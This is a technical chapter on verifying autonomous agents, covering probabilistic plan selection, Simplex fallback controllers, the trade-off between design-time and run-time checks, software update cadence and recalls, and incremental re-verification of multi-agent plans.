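Izzo and colleagues model the agent and its surroundings together as a Markov chain, a set of states in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present one. In the later version of LISA, a state records the agent's beliefs, the latest events and the current step of every plan. The programmer supplies the probabilities that percepts will appear and that actions will succeed. If two plans have the same triggering condition, the next state also depends on which plan the agent chooses, so the model becomes a Markov decision process. PRISM can analyse both kinds of model.

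#### Choosing a plan by calculation

The 2016 paper illustrates plan selection with an unmanned vessel that has to explore two areas, A and B. In its sample program, each area has five blocks and the vessel starts with 15 units of fuel. Exploring a block uses one unit in good weather and two in bad, and the weather in each area is bad with probability 0.1 at every step. The trip out from base uses one unit, as does each move between the areas, and the vessel must keep one unit for the return.

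Suppose that the vessel has just reached area A and finds bad weather there, while the weather in B is good. It can explore a block of A now or move to B first. In either case it will have one unit to spare for later bad weather, because the extra move costs as much as one block's worth of bad weather. If it stays, nine blocks remain, and it completes the mission when at most one of them has bad weather:

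0.9⁹ + 9 × 0.1 × 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.77

If the vessel moves, ten blocks remain and the probability is about 0.74, so it should stay. This calculation assumes no further weather detours. PRISM can include later detours, and Izzo and colleagues propose that the agent use the resulting probabilities to compare its plans.

#### How long the calculation takes

*A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (Izzo, Qu and Veres, 2018) takes its timings from a larger example, in which a vessel searches for sea mines using ten plans, four percepts and four actions. The query is for the minimum probability that the vessel completes the mission within 100 steps. The tests ran on a laptop with a dual-core 2.4 GHz processor and 16 GB of memory.

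| Model | States | Time to build | Time for the query | Probability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Markov chain | 157,072 | 38.1 s | 2.05 s | 0.639 |
| Markov decision process | 270,268 | 38.1 s | 1.90 s | 0.636 |

The decision process has 72 percent more states, yet its query was slightly faster. Izzo and colleagues write that query times are consistent with the growth in states, but their own figures contradict this. As with AJPF, the number of states predicts running time poorly.

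A team can build the model before release, so the running agent only has to query it. A two-second query would be acceptable for a slow vessel deciding whether to go back for a missed area, but far too slow for avoiding a collision, which a separate subsystem handles. Izzo (2017), in *Verification-driven design and programming of autonomous robots*, requires a plan-selection query to finish within one reasoning cycle; otherwise, the agent must suspend the choice until the answer arrives. He warns that longer plans and additional beliefs make the model larger and queries slower. His testing of the run-time method was only preliminary.

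Much of this run-time computation may be avoidable. For a query of this kind, PRISM can compute the probability for every state of the model, so a team could store these values before release. For the Markov chain, 157,072 values at eight bytes each would occupy about 1.3 megabytes, and the agent could look one up almost instantly. Running queries during operation justifies the delay mainly when the model's probabilities change during the mission, for example after a new weather forecast.

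Izzo found a problem in his own vessel when he used LISA at design time. A rule in the vessel's program sets an error belief whenever it holds contradictory beliefs, such as being in drive mode and park mode at the same time. PRISM gave a probability of 0.67 that this would happen within 100 steps, and Izzo concluded that the program's logic probably had a fault. He chose some of the probabilities arbitrarily for the demonstration, so the figure is not a forecast for a real vessel, but it was enough to show that the conflict could occur.

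A run-time query cannot replace a monitor because it uses the same model as the design-time check. If the programmer underestimated how often a sensor fails, the query and the check will both be wrong in the same direction. A monitor that counts the sensor's actual failures could expose the error.

### Simplex: a small verified fallback

LISA keeps an agent checkable by simplifying the whole agent. A team that wants a complex controller, or wants to replace it often, can instead verify a small part that can take over. In this arrangement, which control engineers call Simplex, an unverified controller does the work, a simple verified controller serves as a fallback, and a switch selects between them. On the rover, a neural network might drive, with a fallback that can only brake.

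The switch has to act before the violation occurs. A state is recoverable if the fallback can keep the rover safe from there. The switch's rule must guarantee that if the unverified controller stays in charge until the next check, the rover will still be in a recoverable state, even if the controller gives the worst commands it can. The proof takes three steps.

1. The rover starts in a recoverable state.
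2. At each check, the switch leaves the unverified controller in charge only if every state it could reach before the next check is recoverable. Otherwise the fallback takes over at once, from a state that is still recoverable.
3. Once the fallback is in charge, it keeps the rover safe.

This proof does not depend on how the unverified controller chooses its commands, so the team can retrain the network every week without repeating the proof.

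For the rover, the rule compares the measured distance *d* to the nearest drum with the distance it needs in the worst case:

*d* > *D* + *e* + *x* + *v*²/(2*b*)

*D* is the required distance and *e* the largest measurement error. *x* is how far the rover can travel before the brakes act, *v* the highest speed it can reach by then, and *b* its braking deceleration. Suppose *D* is 0.5 metres, *e* is 0.1 metres, and both acceleration and braking are at most 0.5 metres per second squared. The switch checks every 0.2 seconds, and the brakes take another 0.1 seconds to respond. At its top speed of 1 metre per second, the rover needs 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.9 metres.

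A single limit of 1.9 metres for all speeds would be safe and easy to verify, but if the waypoints lie 1.2 metres from the drums, the fallback would stop the rover before every reading. A limit based on the rover's actual speed avoids this. At 0.5 metres per second, the rover needs just under 1.2 metres, including an allowance for acceleration before the brakes act, so it can take its readings. The more precise rule requires a reliable measurement of speed and a longer proof.

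Switching too cautiously also creates work, since someone may have to enter a radioactive store to restart a stopped rover. If control returns to the network automatically once the distance is sufficient, the two controllers may alternate many times a second. Engineers prevent this by making the distance required to return control larger than the distance that triggers the takeover.

The proof remains valid after a change to the network only if its other premises still hold. A heavier radiation detector can lengthen the braking distance. A larger network on the same processor can delay the switch beyond 0.2 seconds. A programming error in the network might also overwrite the switch's memory unless the system isolates the two. A team therefore has to review each update for its effects on timing, memory and vehicle dynamics, even when it doesn't need to examine the network's decisions.

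Simplex also requires a state in which the machine can safely remain. The rover can stop, unless it is somewhere radiation will damage its electronics. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so it needs a fallback that can fly and land it, which is much harder to verify. Simplex does not ensure that the machine carries out its mission, either. A rover that stays beside its charger never comes too close to a drum, so it would not trigger the switch.

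### Allotting each property

A team can decide where each check belongs by applying the following procedure to one property at a time.

1. Write down everything that the property depends on: the agent's choices, its percepts, the actuators, the surroundings and the timing of the software. If it depends on several of these, split it into one statement for each.
2. Give every statement about the agent's choices to design time. If the search doesn't finish, shorten the list of inputs until it does, and add a monitor that raises an alarm when an input outside the shortened list arrives.
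3. For every other statement, test before release whether it holds, and ask whether it could stop holding later. If it could, look for an independent measurement that would reveal the change, and assign a monitor to it. If no such measurement exists, schedule inspections or record the statement as an unmonitored assumption.
4. Compare the time between the first detectable sign of trouble and the harm with the time needed to detect the sign and respond. If the agent can respond soon enough, send it the alarm as a percept. Otherwise let the monitor block the action, or use a verified fallback that takes over early enough.
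5. Multiply the expected number of events by the measured cost of each, and test the whole system at its busiest. If decisions become too slow, filter the events or move the monitor to another processor before giving up a check.
6. Add the new alarms to the agent's inputs and repeat the design-time check.

For the rover, the procedure gives this result:

| Property | When to check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
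| The agent drives only to waypoints it believes to be clear | Design time | Depends only on the agent's program |
| A waypoint that the agent believes to be clear is clear | Both | Engineers can test the map before release, but drums may move |
| The rover stays at least 0.5 m from every drum | Both | Engineers prove the fallback and the switching rule in advance, and the switch measures the distance in operation |
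| The agent eventually believes it has taken a reading or reported a failure | Design time | No finite run can refute it |
| A reading or a failure report arrives within ten minutes | Run time, after tests | Depends on floors, motors and obstacles that the agent's program does not describe |
| The battery holds enough charge for the return | Run time, after tests | Batteries age, and each route uses a different amount |

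The fourth and fifth rows both come from the requirement that the rover should get its work done. A design-time check can show that no sequence of the listed percepts leaves the agent permanently without a plan, but it cannot show that the drive takes less than ten minutes, because AJPF's model of the surroundings has no clock.

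## Working out the cost when the design keeps changing

Whatever a team assigns to design time, it has to check again when the agent changes. The more often the agent changes, the fewer decisions each check covers, until checking during operation takes less computing time. Three quantities determine where that point lies:

- *V* is the computing time of one full verification.
- *D* is the number of decisions that all copies of the agent make before the next change.
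- *m* is the computing time that a run-time check adds to each decision.

For each version of the agent, a design-time check costs *V* and a run-time check costs *m* × *D*. On computing time alone, verification before release is cheaper when

*V* / *D* < *m*

The two cost the same when the agents have made *V*/*m* decisions.

### Break-even for one robot and for a fleet

Suppose, for illustration, that *V* is 40 machine-hours and *m* is 20 milliseconds. Forty hours is 144,000 seconds, and dividing by 0.02 gives 7.2 million decisions. A robot that makes one decision a second would take 83 days to reach that number. A fleet of 100 would take 20 hours, because one design-time check covers every copy of the program, while each copy must do its own run-time checks.

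| Agents | Decisions by each agent | Time to break even | Run-time checking per week |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 inspection rover | One every 40 seconds | 9.1 years | 5 minutes |
| 1 robot | One a second | 83 days | 3.4 hours |
| 100 robots | One a second | 20 hours | 336 hours |
| 3,000 robots | One a second | 40 minutes | 10,080 hours |

If the design changes every week, a design-time check saves computing time only if it takes less than the figure in the last column. For 3,000 robots, even a check that takes a great deal of computing time is worthwhile. For the rover the limit is five minutes, so its team would need a reason other than saving computing time to run a 40-hour check.

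Measured times give a break-even point of the same order of magnitude. Dividing the 79 minutes of the longest satellite check by the 1.11 milliseconds per decision from *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* gives about 4.3 million decisions, or 49 days at one decision per second. The two measurements come from different programs and computers, so this is only a rough guide.

In the formula, *V* should include the runs that found faults as well as the final successful one. If a new version fails twice and passes on the third attempt, the break-even point rises from 7.2 million decisions to 21.6 million. The term *m* should include only the monitors that the design-time check would make unnecessary. The rover's rangefinder monitor doesn't count, because the rover needs it with or without the check.

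The formula also gives a second of computing on the robot the same weight as a second in a data centre. Running the monitor may have almost no effect on a robot with an idle processor, but it may shorten the patrols of a robot with a small battery. A team can allow for this by multiplying *m* by the weight of a second on board relative to a second in a data centre.

### What the formula leaves out

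The formula adds up computing time but doesn't account for deadlines. Suppose a controller must respond within 50 milliseconds and takes 40 to decide. If a 20-millisecond check has to approve each action, the controller misses every deadline, however many hours are saved on the developer's machines. The team should therefore compare total computing time only after confirming that the decision and the check together meet the deadline in the worst case.

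The comparison also assumes that either check would be enough. AJPF can prove that the rover drives only to waypoints it believes to be clear, and a monitor can enforce this, but even then the guarantees differ. A monitor detects a faulty detour plan only when the rover is about to follow it, and then has to stop the patrol.

Labour can cost more than computing. At an illustrative $1 per machine-hour, the 40-hour check costs $40. If an engineer spends two eight-hour days on each new version at $100 an hour, labour adds $1,600. The total is 41 times the computing cost, so the fleet of 100 breaks even after 34 days instead of 20 hours.

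That calculation assumes that the monitors need no labour, which is unlikely. If each of the 100 robots raises one false alarm a month and a technician spends 15 minutes on each, the alarms take 25 hours of work a month, which costs $2,500 at the same rate. This cost grows with the fleet, whereas the engineer's work takes two days however many robots run the program. Including labour can therefore favour either kind of check, and a team needs records of the labour its own checks require to know which.

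### When changes arrive faster than results

A large fleet spreads the work of a long check over many decisions, but the result doesn't arrive any sooner. To see whether it will arrive before the next change, the team has to compare the verification lead time, *L*, with the interval between changes, *T*.

Suppose verification takes 5 days and the design changes every 7. If the team waits for each result, every version enters service 5 days after the engineers finish it and is 12 days old when the next one replaces it. Any fault the new version corrects stays in service for those extra 5 days. If the team releases each version immediately and verifies it afterwards, the agent runs unverified for 5 days out of 7, or 71 percent of the time.

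When the lead time *L* is longer than the time between changes *T*, a single verification queue falls further behind with each change. With a lead time of 10 days and a change every 7, each version waits 3 days longer for its result than the one before, so the first version waits 10 days and the tenth waits 37.

The team can keep the delay from growing by skipping versions. Whenever a check finishes, the team starts on the newest version and ignores any older unchecked ones. In this example it verifies 7 of every 10 versions, with a delay of 10 to 16 days. The changes in a skipped version still reach the agent as part of a later one, but if that later version fails, the engineers have more changes to search through for the cause.

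Running checks in parallel removes the backlog. The team needs at least *L*/*T* parallel checks, rounded up, which is two in this case. It can then verify every version, but each one still takes 10 days. If the first check finds a fault on day 10, the team will have spent 3 days checking the second version, which probably contains the same fault, and may have to restart both checks. Parallel checks also need more people if most of the lead time is labour.

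Releasing first and verifying afterwards no longer works, because each version's result arrives only after a newer version has replaced it. The agent never runs a program that has already passed verification, even though every version eventually passes. To avoid this, the team has to release less often or shorten *L*, for instance by reusing results from the previous version. Any time a regulator or customer needs for approval adds to *L*.

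### How often deployed agents change

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, says in *Safe to Deploy* (2025) that it repeats the analysis behind its first driverless service before each safety-relevant software update, and before it enters a new area or introduces a new type of vehicle. Waymo's dates show how quickly a deployed system changes, but they can't be used to predict how long model checking would take, because the analysis uses twelve acceptance criteria and is not an exhaustive search.

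When a manufacturer corrects a safety defect in the United States, it files a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), even if the fix is a software update that doesn't require a garage visit. One such filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), covers 3,067 Waymo vehicles that could stop for a school bus and then drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

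The fault first appeared with a release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The vehicles already had a feature that made them move if they were blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. In the August release, Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users will do, and with the new predictions, the software sometimes identified the vehicle as blocking a school bus. Engineers who examined only the prediction software might have found nothing wrong with it, which is a reason to budget for a full *V* unless they can show that a change has no effect elsewhere.

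Waymo filed at least five recalls of its driving system between 10 December 2025 and 19 November 2026. The first concerned school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers the next, for flooded roads, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the one after that, for freeway construction zones. The last two concerned closed freeway lanes and police officers directing traffic by hand, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). Recalls cover only safety defects, and Waymo also issues ordinary releases, so its software changes more often than this.

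Agents built on language models can change when the supplier replaces the model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, 2026) and its successor 60 days later, on 22 September (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). At that pace, a team that adopted each model at once and had a lead time of 5 days would run an unverified agent for 5 days out of 60, or about 8 percent of the time. With a lead time of more than 60 days, each model would be replaced before the team had verified the agent running on it.

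Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, when Opus 5.5 was still the current Opus model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The new models belong to a more capable and expensive line, so a team using Opus had no need to switch. A team that always wants the strongest model has to switch more often, especially if it is willing to change supplier. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight new models released by Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI between 9 and 18 November.

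A team doesn't have to change its agent when a new model is released. TecAdmin gives the earliest retirement date for Fable 5.2 as 9 November 2027, so a team that selects this model by name can keep it for at least a year. One 5-day check would then cover 365 days, if the rest of the agent also stays the same. Customers who rely on a default setting have less control. Opus 5 became the default on one of Anthropic's subscription plans on the day of its release.

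The software around a model can change much faster. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, users of its desktop application have been able to choose between two release channels since 17 November 2026. "Latest" gets a new version about once a day, while "Stable", the default, gets one less often and after more testing. With a 5-day lead time, a team verifying one version at a time could cover only every fifth daily version, and each would be 5 days old before anyone used it.

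Many of these updates may be irrelevant to a given agent, but some add actions that it can take. In the same month, Anthropic began offering business customers features that let Claude operate desktop programs and exchange files with connected applications. A list of possible actions made in October could therefore be incomplete by December, even if the customer had kept the same model. Anthropic also planned to turn on a new version of its projects feature for some organisations from 9 December unless their owners disabled it. A team that wants to control *T* has to watch for changes like these as well as its own.

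### Urgent fixes

Waiting for verification is usually the cautious choice, because the version already in service has passed its check. This changes if someone finds a dangerous flaw in that version. While the correction is being verified, the team has to choose between running a program with a known flaw and running a correction it has not fully checked.

A simple calculation helps with the choice. Let *h* be the expected harm per day from the known flaw, *p* the probability that the correction introduces a new fault that the full check would catch, and *g* the expected harm per day from that fault. Waiting costs *h* × *L*. Releasing at once and verifying afterwards costs *p* × *g* × *L*, if the team withdraws a faulty correction as soon as the check exposes it. The lead time cancels out, so an immediate release is better when

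*h* > *p* × *g*

For example, if the known flaw causes $10,000 of expected harm a day and a new fault would cause $100,000, the team should release the correction at once when the probability that it introduces a new fault is below 10 percent. That probability is hard to estimate for a correction that engineers wrote in a hurry. The team can lower it by checking the most dangerous properties first and releasing the correction only if they hold. It can complete the full verification afterwards.

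Security flaws make waiting riskier because *h* can rise suddenly. An ordinary fault causes harm when the conditions that trigger it arise by chance, but an attacker can create those conditions deliberately, and on many copies of the agent at once. Releasing a fix can reveal the flaw, since attackers can compare the old program with the new one. A slow, staged release then leaves the copies that haven't been updated exposed to attackers who know the flaw.

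Operators can sometimes avoid the choice by restricting what the agent does. Suppose an outsider finds a way to send the inspection rover false reports that a waypoint is clear of drums. As with the moved drum, AJPF's proof still holds but the rover is no longer safe. The operators can stop the rover immediately, losing only some radiation readings, while the engineers correct and check the software that receives the reports.

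Waymo restricted driving in two of its recalls, both for accidental faults rather than attacks. On 20 April 2026, an empty vehicle detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit and drove into it at reduced speed. The same day, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. It was still developing the final correction when it filed the recall 16 days later. On 18 May, seven vehicles entered freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day, began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway service from 25 June. This restriction let Waymo prepare the correction without leaving the vehicles exposed to the fault, but it reduced service for 37 days.

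The first known incident involving the school-bus fault was on 22 September 2025, and Waymo found it by monitoring its vehicles on the road. Its engineers identified the cause in October, and on 30 October a safety committee decided to release the correction outside the normal schedule. After validating the correction, Waymo began installing it on 5 November and updated the fleet in stages until 17 November. Installing a correction in stages limits the damage if it turns out to be faulty, but the last vehicles to be updated keep the original fault for longer. Waymo knew of 12 police citations connected with the fault, the last on 14 November, and no collisions.

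A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had said every vehicle had the correction. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The inquiry has yet to establish why the later incidents happened. If the correction was inadequate, the original flaw continued to cause harm after the correction's release. The calculation above leaves out that possibility, but a team can include it by multiplying *h* by the probability that the correction works. In the earlier example, a correction with a 50 percent chance of working prevents only $5,000 of expected harm a day, so the team should release it at once only if the probability of a new fault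 is below 5 percent.

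## Re-checking an agent's plans after a change

The figures above assume a full verification after every change. If a change affects only a small part of the agent, a team may be able to keep most of the earlier result and check only the rest. The self-modifying agents that Gordon studied depend on this partial re-checking, because every re-check delays their responses. Her paper first appeared in 2000, and the preprint is dated 2011.

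Engineers verify the original plans before release and correct any faults. In the field, an agent makes one small change to its plan at a time. If the changed plan fails its re-check, the agent can try a different change. When several agents depend on one another, the one with the most computing power combines their plans and checks the result.

### Two rovers and a lander

Gordon's running example has three agents on another planet. Rover F collects samples far from base and delivers them to rover I, which takes them to the lander L. The lander transmits data to Earth. A plan here is an agent's whole program, written as a finite set of states with rules for moving between them, whereas in a BDI language it is one rule among many. Rover F is either collecting or delivering, rover I is either receiving or delivering, and the lander is transmitting, pausing or receiving.

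All three act at the same moment, observe the actions that concern them, and move to their next states. If the lander transmits while rover I receives, for example, the lander's next state is "receiving". The agents must satisfy two properties:

□ ¬(I-deliver ∧ L-transmit)

□ (F-deliver → ◇ L-receive)

The upper formula is an invariance property, which forbids a combination of actions. Rover I must never deliver while the lander transmits. The lower formula is a response property, which requires that a response eventually follow a trigger. Whenever rover F delivers, the lander must later receive.

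To check either property, a program has to combine the agents' plans into a joint plan. A joint state contains one state from each agent, so there are 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 joint states. The agents have two, two and three possible actions, so there are also 12 joint actions. The joint plan is therefore a table of 12 × 12 = 144 entries. Each entry gives the next joint state, or is blank if one of the agents cannot do its part of the action. Gordon's model checker found that the original plans satisfy both properties.

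### Changes that are safe without a check

Suppose the lander's transmitter is damaged and the lander deletes "transmit" from its plan. Gordon proves that this change needs no re-check. A plan satisfies a property if every endless sequence of actions it allows satisfies the property. Deleting an action or a transition can only remove sequences, so the earlier check covered all those that remain. The same is true of narrowing the condition on a transition. The proof holds for any property expressible in temporal logic and for plans of any size.

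Deleting a transition preserves response properties, even when the transition lies between a trigger and its response. The deletion removes the whole sequence, including the trigger, so no remaining sequence has a trigger without a response.

The proof covers only endless sequences, so it leaves out the case where an agent carries out the trigger and then reaches a state whose only exit is gone. The real agent would stay there without responding. Similarly, a stricter condition on the inspection rover's detour plan made the rover safe but could leave it with nothing to do. Gordon assumes that every plan still specifies a next state for each action the other agents might take. She also says that the agent must check that its plan has not become useless, and was still developing an efficient way to do this. A team that relies on her result for a response property should therefore check separately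 that no reachable joint state has lost all its exits.

Adding a transition or widening a condition can create new sequences, so neither is safe in general. A new transition might lead directly to a forbidden action, or complete a loop that the agent can repeat forever without giving a required response.

An agent can also move a condition from one transition to another that leaves the same state. If the receiving transition already exists, or leads back to the same state, the agent can reach no new states or actions, so every invariance property still holds. But a response property may fail. In one of Gordon's examples, action *d* must eventually follow action *a*, but the changed plan allows the agent to repeat *a* forever.

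### Why a safe change can fail among several agents

These results about moving conditions hold for a single plan, including a joint plan that all the agents share and change as a unit. They can fail when each agent changes its own plan.

From its "transmitting" state, the lander normally moves to "receiving" when rover F delivers, rover I receives and the lander transmits. A change might keep it in "transmitting" instead. This only moves a condition to a transition back to the same state, so the lander's plan on its own still satisfies every invariance property it satisfied before.

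But the lander's plan never satisfied the ban on simultaneous delivery and transmission by itself, because it lets the lander transmit regardless of what rover I is doing. The joint plan satisfied the ban because rover I was never in its delivering state while the lander was in its transmitting state. Gordon points out that the change makes this joint state reachable. Following the plans one step further shows that the joint plan then no longer satisfies the ban, because rover I's only option in that state is to deliver, and the lander is still allowed to transmit.

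Widening one agent's condition can also cause a problem, because it may create a new transition in the joint plan. A joint transition exists only if some joint action meets every agent's condition, and the wider condition may allow the first such action. Deletion and narrowing remain safe because they can only remove or narrow joint transitions, and they do not require rebuilding the joint plan.

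This table gives the fastest method that Gordon found for each change. The next two parts explain the restarted search and the local test.

| Change | One plan, invariance | One plan, response | Separate plans, either property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete an action or transition, or narrow a condition | No check | No check | No check |
| Widen a condition | Local test | Local test | Restarted search |
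| Add a transition | Restarted search | Restarted search | Restarted search |
| Move a condition to an existing transition to another state | No check | Local test | Restarted search |
| Move a condition to a transition back to the same state | No check | Restarted search | Restarted search |
| Move a condition to a new transition to another state | Restarted search | Restarted search | Restarted search |

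### Restarting the search where the plan changed

The change to the lander alters one entry in the lander's own table. In the joint table, it can affect only the entries for the same joint action in joint states where the lander is transmitting. There are four such states, so the program recalculates 4 entries out of 144:

| Joint state (F, I, L) | Next state before | Next state after |
|---|---|---|
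| collecting, receiving, transmitting | delivering, delivering, receiving | delivering, delivering, transmitting |
| delivering, receiving, transmitting | delivering, delivering, receiving | delivering, delivering, transmitting |
| collecting, delivering, transmitting | blank | blank |
| delivering, delivering, transmitting | blank | blank |

The last two entries stay blank because the joint action requires rover I to receive, which it cannot do in its delivering state.

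The search then restarts from the altered joint states that the original search had reached, which here are the first two in the table. The original search cannot have reached the others, because it would have found the forbidden combination there. From each starting state, the program first follows only the changed action and then searches as usual. It reaches "delivering, delivering, transmitting", where rover I delivers while the lander transmits, and reports a violation, so the lander has to reject the change.

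For an invariance property, the restarted search can skip any other state that the original search visited, because that search already tested every action available there. It cannot skip these states for a response property, because a new route to an old state may include a trigger that has not yet had its response.

The fraction of the joint table that needs recalculating is one divided by the product of the number of states the changed agent has and the number of joint actions, which is 1/36 for the lander. The restarted search has no such limit. In the worst case, the changed action leads back to every part of the plan, and the search takes as long as a full one.

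### A local test for widened conditions

When an agent widens a condition in a single plan, Gordon's method can avoid a search. The widened transition leads to a state that the agent could already reach from the same state, so only the newly permitted actions need checking.

For an invariance property, the change is safe if the original search never reached the transition's starting state or if none of the new actions is forbidden. For a response property, the test depends on the old condition:

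1. If every action in the old condition was a response, some earlier trigger may have relied on this transition for its response. Each new action must then be a response too, and none may be a trigger.
2. If the old condition included an action that was not a response, the agent could already pass through without responding, so no trigger relied on this transition. It is enough that none of the new actions is a trigger.

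A change that passes the test is safe, but the test also rejects some safe changes. For example, a new action may fail to respond at this transition although a response always follows later. The test rejects this change because it checks only one transition.

### The measured times

Gordon compared these methods with full re-verification, using three agents with randomly generated plans of 25 or 45 states each and 12 joint actions. Three 45-state plans have 91,125 joint states and a joint table of 1,093,500 entries. She tested five invariance and five response properties, with six runs for each, on a Sun Ultra 10 workstation. All the methods received the same plans and changes.

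The times below are averages over 30 runs and include the time to combine the plans where a method requires it. In two places Gordon's printed total differs from the sum of its parts, and the table gives the sum. In one of them, the full check of 25-state plans after an altered entry, she prints 0.341 seconds, but the parts add up to 0.056.

| Change and property | States per plan | Full check | Restarted search | Local test |
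|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One entry altered in separate plans, invariance | 25 | 0.056 s | 0.0004 s | |
| | 45 | 0.405 s | 0.0011 s | |
| One entry altered in separate plans, response | 25 | 0.121 s | 0.0096 s | |
| | 45 | 0.771 s | 0.093 s | |
| Condition widened in one joint plan, invariance | 25 | 0.024 s | 0.000002 s | 0.000001 s |
| | 45 | 0.205 s | 0.000003 s | 0.000002 s |
| Condition widened in one joint plan, response | 25 | 96.6 s | 94.7 s | 0.000007 s |
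| | 45 | 2,870.8 s | 2,423.6 s | 0.000006 s |

When an entry was altered, the restarted search checked invariance properties about 150 times as fast as a full check on the smaller plans and 350 times as fast on the larger ones. For response properties it was only 13 times as fast, falling to 8 times as the plans grew.

The last row shows the paper's best-known speed-up. The local test took 6 microseconds and the full check almost 48 minutes, a factor of nearly half a billion. This speed-up applies to one kind of change (widening a condition in a single joint plan) and one kind of property (response). In the same runs, the restarted search was only slightly faster than the full check, and the difference was not statistically significant.

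Much of this speedup arises because the full check looks for every violation and starts another search whenever it finds a suspicious state. In the 45-state runs, it found an average of 12,553 violations. When the altered entries caused no violations, the full check of response properties took 0.77 seconds, which would make the local test about 130,000 times as fast. An agent deciding whether to accept a change needs to know only whether there is a violation, so a full check that stopped at the first one would have been a fairer baseline.

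The local test also rejected 73 percent of the changes. According to Gordon, for the smaller plans 33 percent of its predictions were false alarms, and for the larger plans 50 percent were. If those are percentages of all 30 predictions, 10 of the 22 rejections were wrong for the smaller plans and 15 of the 22 were wrong for the larger plans.

Gordon replies that the test is fast enough for an agent to try many changes until one passes. At the measured acceptance rate, it would need about four attempts, which would take less than 30 microseconds in total. This is a reasonable answer if many changes would help the agent equally. But if a rover with a jammed wheel needs one particular new action, it can't use that action if the test rejects it by mistake.

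She also suggests running the restarted search whenever the local test rejects a change, which would remove the false alarms. But the local test rejects every change that causes a violation, and the search is slow on those changes. With her version of the search, the average time for the larger plans would probably stay close to 40 minutes.

The results also depend on how she generated the plans. She removed every trigger from them so that they would satisfy the response properties at the start, since there was then nothing to respond to. Plans in real use have triggers and responses throughout, so their rates of violations and false alarms could be quite different. She also implemented the rover example and reports significant speed-ups, but gives no figures.

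Several assumptions limit the incremental methods:

- The property must have held before the change. If an earlier check missed a violation, the restarted search may never return to it.
- The property must concern what happens now or later. Gordon does not claim that the methods are sound for a requirement that one event must come before another, such as "the rover drives only after it has tested its brakes".
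- Each check covers one altered entry. Adding an action usually alters several, and Gordon leaves open whether to check them one by one or start again from scratch.
- The methods do not handle deadlines or probabilities, so they cannot re-check a requirement that the lander must receive within ten minutes.

### Reopening one part of a modular proof

Gordon's restarted search still needs the joint plan, which grows quickly as agents are added. A fourth agent with 45 states would increase the number of joint states from 91,125 to about 4.1 million.

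Assume-guarantee reasoning lets an engineer check each component separately, without building the joint plan. Each component has an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee about its own behaviour, which holds as long as the assumption does. The engineer then proves that the guarantees together imply the property of the whole system. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) credits the method to Amir Pnueli, who formulated it for model checking.

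Checking agents separately reduces the work of re-checking after a change, as Dennis and colleagues' example of two rescue robots shows. They checked each robot once and, assuming that messages arrive, concluded that the lifter frees any person the searcher believes it has found.

If a programmer rewrites the lifter's plan for moving rubble, only the lifter needs another search. The searcher's program is unchanged, and the logic uses the lifter's guarantee, not its plan.

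If the team discovers that the radio sometimes loses messages, the assumption is false, but both model-checking results still hold. In Dennis and colleagues' method, new knowledge about the environment changes only the assumptions and the conclusions drawn from them. Repairing the proof may still require changing an agent. For example, if the searcher has to repeat each message until the lifter acknowledges it, both robots' code changes and both need to be checked again.

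An interface change removes much of the saving. Suppose the searcher can now also report a "possible person". The lifter's program has not changed, but its earlier check covered only the messages in the searcher's old code. The model checker has to check the program again with the new message, and the engineer has to decide what the lifter should guarantee when it receives that message. The same would happen on the inspection rover if the mapping software began to report "unknown" as well as "clear" and "not clear".

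The results for the other components still hold if the changed component provides everything it guaranteed before, needs no new assumptions, and sends only outputs that were on the old list. A team can test these conditions before deciding how much to re-check.

When a change makes two robots depend on each other, the engineer has to re-examine the reasoning that combines their guarantees, even if every separate check succeeds. For example, each robot might guarantee to send a message if the other eventually sends one. Both guarantees hold if the robots wait for each other forever, so they do not imply that either robot ever sends anything.

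#### The alternative of one model for everything

A hybrid automaton combines decisions and physical motion in one model. Each of its states contains equations that describe how quantities such as speed or fuel pressure change, and a decision is a jump from one state to another. Dennis and colleagues give two reasons why combining them makes changes laborious. The general part of a decision procedure is hard to separate from the part that depends on a particular controller, so less of it can be reused. The models also scale poorly as the decisions become more complex.

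If engineers modelled a satellite's decisions and motion in a single hybrid automaton, changing the rule for switching to a spare fuel line would change that automaton, and an earlier proof about the whole automaton would no longer apply. If they modelled the agent separately, they would recheck the agent and keep their analysis of the thrusters. With the separate agent, though, they would need other methods to prove some facts about motion that they could prove with the hybrid automaton.

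Physical tests may also reveal that an assumption is wrong. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe a system for grasping space debris. The system had 20 formal requirements and already existed when its developers verified it, partly with a program verifier and partly with run-time monitors. The limits of the real hardware caused problems for some requirements that had appeared to be met in simulation. A modular proof makes such a discovery easier to handle, because it shows which conclusions depended on the failed assumption. Farrell and colleagues regard modularity as central to assuring real robots.

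### Newer tools for re-checking

Modules limit re-verification only if the designers put the boundaries in the right places, and some changes affect several modules. *Syntax-driven Incremental Program Verification of Matching Logic Properties* (Bianculli, Filieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that automatically finds the part of a program that a change affects. The tool checks programs in a large subset of C, so on the inspection rover it would suit the distance-measuring software better than it would suit the BDI agent.

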